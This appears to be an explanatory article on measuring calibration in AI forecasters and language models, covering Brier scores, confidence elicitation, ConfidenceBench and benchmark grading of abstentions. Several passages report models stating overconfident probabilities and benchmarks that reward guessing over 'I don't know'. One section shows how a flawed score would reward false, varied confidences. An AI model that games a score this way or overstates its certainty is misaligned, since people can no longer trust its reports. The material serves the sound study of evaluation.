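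Cassi's developers openly use the market price. When their system's forecast differs greatly from it, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This review improved an earlier version's Brier score by almost 0.01. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some referred to them in their explanations. Using the market is sensible for someone who wants an accurate probability, but the difference between a forecaster's score and the market's is a better measure of what the forecaster adds.

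Using that difference also avoids a defect in the published index, whose values from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old. It fell because the institute adds the average difficulty of all market questions to each adjusted score before converting it, and that average had risen.

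### Contests on shared questions

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results were apparently not yet public in early December. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, already runs a contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. One team is made up of ten experienced forecasters, called "Pros", and the other of the ten best bots. The bots are chosen by their results on a separate set of questions, so that a bot can't get onto the team through lucky answers in the contest. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

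The bots' score is a paired difference between log scores. For a question that resolves "yes", it is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bot team's probability and p the Pros'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did (e^−0.2 is 0.82). In spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, Metaculus reported an average of −1.25, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported a score of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935, so the two teams were practically level on the summer questions.

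Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest for individuals. Yet in Wilson's individual ranking for the summer, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Individual rankings are noisier than the team comparison, because with hundreds of entrants some will finish near the top by luck. On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems and skilled people now seem about equally accurate, and contests of this size are too small to show which is ahead.

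### Contests that reward only first place

Leaderboards can also change what people forecast. Suppose one question remains in a tournament, you and the leader both think the event has an 80% chance, and the leader will forecast 80%. You trail by 0.03 in total Brier score. If you also forecast 80%, you will finish second. If you forecast 100%, you gain 0.04 on the leader if the event happens, so you have an 80% chance of winning. Your expected score gets worse by 0.04, but that doesn't matter if only first place counts.

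If you trail by 0.10 instead, forecasting the likely outcome with certainty can't gain you enough to catch up. You can win only if the event doesn't happen, in which case any forecast of 73% or lower would put you ahead. The contest therefore rewards forecasts that differ from the leader's, in either direction.

The leader in a forecasting contest wants to differ as little as possible from a rival, because two players who make identical forecasts keep the same gap between them whatever happens. In 2010, MacKay was ahead of his head of department with a few matches left, and he replaced his own probabilities with more cautious ones to protect his lead. They turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers', which his rival had been submitting all along.

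MacKay proposes collecting all forecasts before the first match, so that nobody can react to the standings. This helps, but an entrant in a large field can still gamble from the start, since someone who gives deterministic answers often wins a short series. Paying everyone in proportion to their score removes the incentive to gamble. MacKay warns that a bonus for passing a fixed threshold would bring it back.

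### Pushing averages away from the middle

Moving a forecast towards certainty can also be an honest improvement when the forecast is an average of several people's probabilities. Even without this adjustment, MacKay notes that the average forecast scores better than its members do on average under any convex proper score, such as the Brier score. With forecasts of 60% and 80% for an event that happens, the members' Brier scores average 0.10, and the score for 70% is 0.09. The average can still score worse than the best member. In Metaculus's summer contest, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far behind the top ten.

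The average of several forecasts tends to be too close to the base rate because it doesn't account for the separate evidence each forecaster may have. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two advisers each receive an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. Each honestly reports 70% or 30%, depending on the clue. If both say 70%, the average is 70%, but two agreeing clues are stronger evidence than one. Both clues point to "yes" with probability 0.7² if the event will happen and 0.3² if it won't, so the correct forecast is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

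| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| One adviser alone | 0.210 |
| Average of the two | 0.193 |
| Average, moved to 84% or 16% when they agree | 0.181 |
| Average, moved to 100% or 0% when they agree | 0.195 |

Moving outward gains 0.012, but going all the way to certainty gives a worse score than leaving the average alone.

The size of the correction depends on how much the forecasters have in common. Suppose n forecasters are all calibrated, their forecasts vary equally, and each pair has a correlation of r. The best straight-line adjustment multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by

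n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the two advisers, r is 0.16 and the factor is 1.72, which turns 70% into 84%. At r = 0.8 the factor is only 1.11, and if the forecasters always agree, it is 1, because the second opinion adds nothing. xAI's entry in ForecastBench averaged eight forecasts by the same model. These forecasts probably shared most of their evidence and therefore needed little adjustment. Evaluators can estimate the factor from past questions but should test it on new ones.

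### Are language models overconfident about the future?

The correction also assumes that the individual forecasters are calibrated. If they are overconfident, their average may already have about the right level of confidence, and pushing it closer to 0 or 1 would make it overconfident again.

The evidence on language models' calibration is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, and mostly scored worse than the base rate. Xu, Tang and colleagues also say in their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that language-model forecasters often have calibration problems. But Cassi's developers told Bastani and colleagues that they don't recalibrate their system's forecasts, because current models are already broadly well calibrated. They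 had reason to check this, since any easy correction would have raised their score.

Li and colleagues' data fall in between. For Claude Opus on the later Polymarket questions, miscalibration accounted for 0.012 of a Brier score of 0.193, so perfect recalibration would have lowered the score to 0.181. Most of the remaining loss came from not knowing enough about the events. We can't tell from the 0.012 figure whether the forecasts were too bold or too cautious.

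Caution can also worsen a forecaster's score. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about US interest rates, in which an AI system performed as well as the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market's forecast was in the low 90s, and the AI system's was at times below 90%. Forecasting 100% rather than 92% reduced the superforecasters' Brier penalty by less than 0.01, but the penalty would have been 1 if there had been no cut.

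A forecaster who is well calibrated overall can also be consistently wrong in one field. Alexander reports that human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

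## Getting a confidence from a language model and scoring it

A language model usually answers a question without giving a probability, so an evaluator who wants to use the Brier score must first get one. The evaluator can read the probabilities that the model computes for its words, repeat the question and measure how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state how confident it is. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

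### The model's probabilities for its words

Word probabilities are easiest to use with multiple-choice questions. The evaluator asks for a single letter, and the model computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. The evaluator keeps only the scores for A, B, C and D, takes the exponential of each, and divides by the sum of the four exponentials to get probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the chosen letter is the confidence, and computing it takes no extra runs of the model.

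The results vary widely between models and tasks. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, was badly overconfident when placing pieces in a collaborative puzzle. Its average probability over 554 placements was 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right. Its Brier score was 0.439, slightly better than the 0.466 it would have scored by claiming certainty every time. The probabilities carried some information, since the model gave a right placement a higher probability than a wrong one about 64% of the time.

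Companies often don't let outsiders see these probabilities. Even when they do, the probabilities are hard to interpret for answers longer than a single letter. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer, but each has its own probability, so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. Chat models also tend to begin with words like "Certainly" or "Sure". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites this habit, along with earlier evidence that the probabilities of chat models' first words match the models' accuracy poorly.

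### Agreement among repeated answers

Measuring agreement between replies avoids the problem of wording. The evaluator asks the model the same question several times, samples each reply at random, and groups the replies by meaning. If four out of five replies name Canberra, the confidence in Canberra is 80%.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew five replies to each open-ended question and used a second model to group the replies that meant the same thing. They added up the probabilities of the wordings in each group. To summarize the spread in one number, called *semantic entropy*, they averaged minus the logarithm of the groups' probabilities. A higher value means less confidence. Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so it needs converting to one before the Brier score can be applied.

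Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing, even when each answer looks definite on its own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

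But a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. When the same researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least half of the replies agreed on a single wrong number. Agreement also depends on the temperature setting. At zero, the replies will nearly always match, whether or not they are right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of how useful agreement is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article in *Nature*. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four models. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table's percentages are calculated from the article's rounded scores.

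| Model | Right / wrong, single answer | Right / wrong, after the check | Share right of answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 63% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, so agreement was informative for all four models. But two matching answers from Gemini were right 87% of the time, and two from Claude only 63%. Treating agreement as 100% confidence would make either model look overconfident, so evaluators need to recalibrate it separately for each model. The method also requires at least one extra run per question.

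### Stated confidence

The third method is to ask the model, as part of the question, for the probability that its answer is correct, as a percentage. The evaluator then divides the number in the reply by 100. This works with any model that produces text and needs only one run.

The stated confidence is also generated text, however, and need not match the model's word probabilities. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in 30 openly available models on eight tasks with fixed answer options, using a scale from 0 to 10 for stated confidence. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Smaller models mostly wrote 8 or 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a sure answer from a doubtful one. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt also changed the stated confidence, and cues that raised it did not bring it closer to the word probabilities.

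*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. An evaluator who asks a model to reassess its own answer may therefore get a lower confidence by presenting the answer as someone else's.

Recalibration can correct consistent overconfidence, but sometimes the corrected confidence is still almost uninformative. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.337 for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on Humicroedit, a set of news headlines that people edited to be funny. Recalibration lowered the score to 0.235. The uncertainty term in Murphy's formula can't exceed 0.25, so the resolution was at most about 0.015. The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated and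 also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Developers build a language model in two stages. *Pretraining* produces a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for good results.

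The loss in pretraining is the log score of the model's probabilities for the next piece of text. Because the log score is strictly proper, the expected loss is lowest when those probabilities match the true frequencies. If 30% of the sentences that begin a certain way continue with a certain word, the best probability for that word is 30%.

No real model reaches that ideal. Kalai and colleagues' article gives a simple argument for why even an imperfect model should end up calibrated in a weaker sense. Choose a cutoff and consider all the texts to which the model gives a probability above it. Suppose that the model assigns these texts a total probability of P, while they make up a share Q of real text. Now multiply the probability of each of them by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is still one. The expected log loss changes by

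ln(1 − P + sP) − Q ln s

At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this expression is P − Q. If P is 60% and Q is 50%, the slope is positive, so reducing s lowers the loss. The best factor is two thirds, which brings the total down to 50% and lowers the loss by 0.02. So a model with a gap between P and Q has not reached a minimum of its loss, and training should remove the gap if the model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

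The conclusion is weaker than a low ECE because it covers only a single cutoff. It also doesn't require knowledge, because a model that gave every possible text the same probability would have no gap either.

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted in a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues. They compare the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions with how often those letters were right. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, and visibly less so afterwards. Reinforcement learning doesn't use the log score, so the rescaling argument no longer applies.

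Later work tested this explanation more directly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and predicts that base models will be calibrated over these groups when they answer without writing out their reasoning first. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The paper also compares the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it. Developers made the first by training Mistral-7B further on example conversations, still with a next-word loss. They made the second by training the first on people's preferences between pairs of answers, using a loss that is not a proper scoring rule. Only this last model was significantly miscalibrated, as one would expect if the loss function is responsible. Three models are a small sample, but they share the same starting point.

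Stated confidence shows a similar difference. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, its average ECE was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for models trained to follow instructions. Even the base models stated their confidence poorly. Pretraining teaches them to predict text, and people rarely write down an accurate probability that they are right.

### Calibrated text and calibrated confidence

Calibration can refer to a language model's distribution over the texts it could generate or to the confidence that accompanies an answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that well-calibrated base models must make errors, and they add that post-trained models "should be poorly calibrated". These claims seem to conflict with the idea that calibration is a virtue, but the conflict disappears once we distinguish the two meanings.

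Suppose that documents always state a person's birthday as a plain date, and a base model that has never seen Mia Holdner's birthday has to complete "Mia Holdner was born on". If it gives each of 365 dates the same probability, its distribution is calibrated in the first sense. The software then draws one date, and the reader sees a statement that expresses no uncertainty but is false 364 times out of 365. Developers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

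An assistant that knows just as little could reply "I don't know", or give a date with a confidence of 0.3%. Either reply would imitate the documents poorly, because they always give a plain date. The assistant is therefore miscalibrated in the first sense, but its confidence is calibrated in the second.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem makes the first half of this precise. It gives a lower limit on the share of generated texts that contain errors:

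error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid texts, E is the number of erroneous ones, and δ is the gap between P and Q from the rescaling argument, with the cutoff at 1/E. The term m is the error rate of a test that classifies a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as erroneous otherwise. This error rate is measured on an even mixture of real texts and randomly chosen errors.

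In the birthday example there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates gives each one 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the test rejects everything. The test is therefore wrong on all the real examples, which are half of the mixture, so m is one half. The gap is zero, so the theorem implies that at least 99.5% of the completions will be false, and the true figure is 99.7%.

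A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, although m is still one half. This is consistent with the theorem because the model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the documents, which makes δ equal to 1. An assistant can avoid the errors only by departing from the distribution of the text it was trained on.

For facts with no pattern behind them, the article also links the error rate to how often each fact occurs in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear often. These results concern base models, and the 2025 preprint says hallucinations are inevitable only for them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains that hallucinations are avoidable because models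 can abstain when they are uncertain.

Scoring answers with the Brier score measures the second kind of calibration. Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions about birthdays, has reliable information for 800 and has to guess the other 200. If it states every date as a certainty, its Brier score is about 0.2. If it states the same dates but gives the guesses a confidence of 1 in 365, the score is about 0.0005. The dates are wrong just as often, but the reader can now tell which ones to ignore. A calibrated base model contains the information needed to assign these confidences, because its guesses would scatter across the calendar if someone repeated the question.

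### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested whether current assistants can state such a confidence. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that the answers could not enter any model's training data. A quarter of the questions require the reader to imagine physical events, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. Another asks for particular words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest are unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

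The prompt requires a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer is right, with 100 defined as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered each question once, with internet access and a minute per question.

The benchmark treats a refusal as a randomly chosen answer with 25% confidence. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, the same as the benchmark's baseline for guessing every answer at random and reporting 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have given an unfair advantage to models that refuse the hardest questions.

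The table compares each Brier score with the scores of two simpler strategies. The third column is the error rate, which is what the same answers would have scored with 100% confidence every time. The fourth is the score for giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence every time.

| | Accuracy | Always "100%" | Always its own accuracy | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.103 |
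| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.173 | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| Human | 70.5% | 0.295 | 0.208 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.234 | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.242 | 0.183 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.279 | 0.201 | 0.131 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.295 | 0.208 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.251 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.310 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.255 | 0.190 | 0.149 |
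| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.292 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.327 | 0.220 | 0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.306 | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.394 | 0.239 | 0.227 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.422 | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.447 | 0.367 − 0.120 = 0.247 | 0.367 |

Every model scored better than it would have by claiming certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 instead of 0.173, and the human scored 0.105 instead of 0.295. The human was wrong much more often than Gemini but almost made up for it by giving low confidence to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gemini's score with lower accuracy but more informative confidences.

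The fourth column is harder to beat, because that requires confidences that separate right answers from wrong ones. Twelve of the fifteen models beat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro only equalled it, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse by 0.120. Flash-Lite's confidences were nearly all close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right. It was one of the newest models in the test, so newer models are not always better at this.

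More reasoning seems to have helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high, though the last two scores are too close to separate. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right considerably more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

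Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score expected from someone who picks letters at random and always says 25%. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, was right 67% of the time. The comparison is of limited use because the benchmark asks only for confidence in the chosen option. An honest confidence p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is low when the answer is almost certainly wrong as well as when it is almost certainly right. A test-taker could get a perfect score by choosing an option they knew was wrong and giving it 0%. The prompt doesn't mention scoring, so there is no reason to think any model did this. Asking for a probability for each of the four options would remove the loophole.

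One volunteer can't represent people in general, and the volunteer's published figures don't quite match: the accuracies for the four equal-sized categories average 66%, but the overall accuracy is given as 70.5%. Also, 200 questions are too few to detect small differences. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, the standard error of their mean is about 0.01, five times the gap between the human and the two leading models.

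Refusals add a smaller uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and the published counts exclude refusals. If its score also excludes them, including them would raise the score from 0.133 to about 0.143. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so the ranking doesn't cover later models.

### A model that was sure of everything

Averages over many questions can hide how little a model varies its confidence. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) gave eight models twelve short factual questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other. The automatic grader marked four of its answers wrong, and the model had stated 100 for all four.

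Two of those four answers were right but had been marked wrong because the names didn't match the answer key exactly. The model had written "Robert B. Laughlin" where the key had no middle initial, and "Lord Ismay" where the key had "Hastings Ismay". Counting these as correct raises the model's score to ten out of twelve and lowers its overconfidence from 33 percentage points to about 16. The flat confidences are still a problem. Oliveira imagines a company that sends an answer to a human reviewer whenever the stated confidence is below 80, and none of this model's wrong answers would have reached that reviewer.

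Three other models stated the same confidence for every question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied its confidence much more, averaging about 92 on right answers and 79 on wrong ones. Flash did vary its confidence on a separate set of 24 questions with a scale from 1 to 10, and its confidence there had a correlation of 0.55 with being right. The questions and the scale both changed, so we can't tell which made the difference. Either way, a model's behaviour with one prompt is weak evidence about its behaviour with another.

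Oliveira wanted the score to show when a model doesn't vary its confidence. The score starts at 100 × (1 − Brier score), so higher is better here, and two penalties then reduce it. If σ is the standard deviation of the twelve confidences and r is the difference between the highest and the lowest, the total deduction is

20 × max(0, 1 − σ/10) + 10 × max(0, 1 − r/50)

The 10 and the 50 are the middle of the range that Oliveira proposes for future rounds. With these values Flash starts at 67, loses 26 points and ends at 41, which is its published score. (Oliveira gives the score before penalties as 60, but the published formula gives 67.)

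The penalties make the rule improper. Suppose a forecaster has a 70% chance of being right on each of the twelve questions. Stating 70 every time gives an expected score of 79 before penalties and 49 after them. If the forecaster instead says 95 for one question, 45 for another and 70 for the rest, neither penalty applies. The two false numbers lower the score before penalties by only about one point, so the final expected score rises from 49 to 78.

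A forecaster who knows all twelve answers for certain also scores badly. Reporting 100% confidence every time earns only 70 points, while falsely reporting 50% on one answer earns 98. Training a model on this score would teach it to vary its confidences whether or not its knowledge varied. An evaluator who wants to see whether the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones can instead report the resolution alongside the plain Brier score.

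### How people read a stated confidence

A well-calibrated number is useful only if readers understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. The interviewees all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as "85%" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

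In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, given as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer itself. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, and then learned whether it was right.

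High confidence raised the average rating only from 3.62 to 3.77. Whether the answer was right made a difference of about the same size. The form of the confidence signal had no clear effect on the ratings, so percentages did no better than labels, although most interviewees had said they preferred numbers.

Learning the truth had a much larger effect. Trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it turned out to be right. Confident errors reduced trust more than hesitant ones did. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots might do better to err on the side of caution. That would protect trust, but deliberately understating confidence is also miscalibration, and it would lead people to check answers that didn't need checking.

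The small effect of the confidence signals may be partly due to the study's design. The researchers paired high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so the signal carried no information, and participants saw too few examples to learn whether it was reliable. They also had no decision to make.

In a smaller study, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with help from an AI system that displayed confidence scores, so they had a reason to use the scores. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%.

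## Grading answers that come without a probability

Few tests of language models ask for a confidence level. The grader usually records only whether an answer is right, wrong or missing, and the headline result is accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains, so it should answer whenever p is above zero.

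Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly more general version in their *Nature* article. If the test-taker doesn't know which answers the grader will accept, but the list of possible answers is finite and at least one will be accepted, then some answer must have a positive chance of earning credit, so abstaining is never the best choice. A model that guesses 1,000 birthdays without any information about them will get about three right, so it will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains. Better models still face this incentive, because some questions, such as those about unpublished birthdays, will remain unanswerable.

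### Penalties and thresholds

The usual remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), which is the *confidence threshold*, t.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
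| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who starts from a threshold t can calculate the penalty as L = t/(1 − t). The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

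Rewarding abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering again raises the expected score only when p is above t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. The *Nature* article mostly uses the reward version, because "abstaining earns 75% credit" is easier to understand than a penalty of 3.

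These ideas are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. Exams have also used this kind of marking. The United Nations University gives the example of older versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, which penalized wrong answers. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average (1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0). The confidence threshold for answering is then only 20%, so a student who can rule out even one option should guess.

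### How common benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four popular leaderboards in June 2025, covering tasks such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, the software test, admitting that the bug can't be found scores the same as submitting a faulty repair.

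The tenth, WildBench, uses other language models to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten, also reports a calibration error, although its main result is accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model always reports 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are false and the highest possible when they are all true. They often prefer a model to withhold a doubtful answer, since some readers ignore warnings about low confidence.

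### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, an older benchmark, already separates errors from abstentions by having a language model grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of 4,326 questions, which the consistency test in the previous section also used. Ideally, the tested model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and skip those it was unsure about. Developers nevertheless often report only the accuracy.

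Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on these questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
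| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the scoring is unstated, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it made more than three times as many errors. A penalty of 1 per error reverses the order, with GPT-5-mini scoring −4.8 points and o4-mini −56.2. Any penalty above about 0.08 puts GPT-5-mini ahead. An earlier summary by Kalai and colleagues, based on a separate run, shows the same pattern. The GPT-5 model got 22% right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong.

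When told to guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. It answered another 62% of the questions but got only about 6% more of them right. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, so its abstentions had mostly been sensible.

Penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. If a model that knew every fact were marked wrong on all of those questions, its score would be 0.97 without a penalty but only 0.70 with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer.

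### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adapt to a penalty it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which put the scoring rule in the question. They tested this on SimpleQA with the same four models and the same consistency check, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree.

The table gives each model's average score without the check, followed by its score with the check. "L = 0" is plain accuracy.

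| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models when the scoring rule was not stated, so a developer competing on accuracy would have rejected it even though it removed many errors. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

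Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, where errors carry no penalty, so Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure for that case. The model chose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The gains of one or two points at L = 0 therefore come from a second attempt, not from abstention. With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the scoring was unstated, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile.

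Stating the rule did change the models' own behaviour. Without the check, all four scored higher at L = 1 when they were told about the penalty, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude abstained on about a third of the questions by default, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

But the models didn't adapt enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even with the rule stated, so each would have done better by never answering. A score below zero means that when told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure, the models were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered, and they also fell short at 90%. A model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right would have stayed above both thresholds, so this is direct evidence of overconfidence, obtained without asking for probabilities.

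Kalai and colleagues did not intend the experiment to rank the four models. They used default settings and did not adjust for differences in cost.

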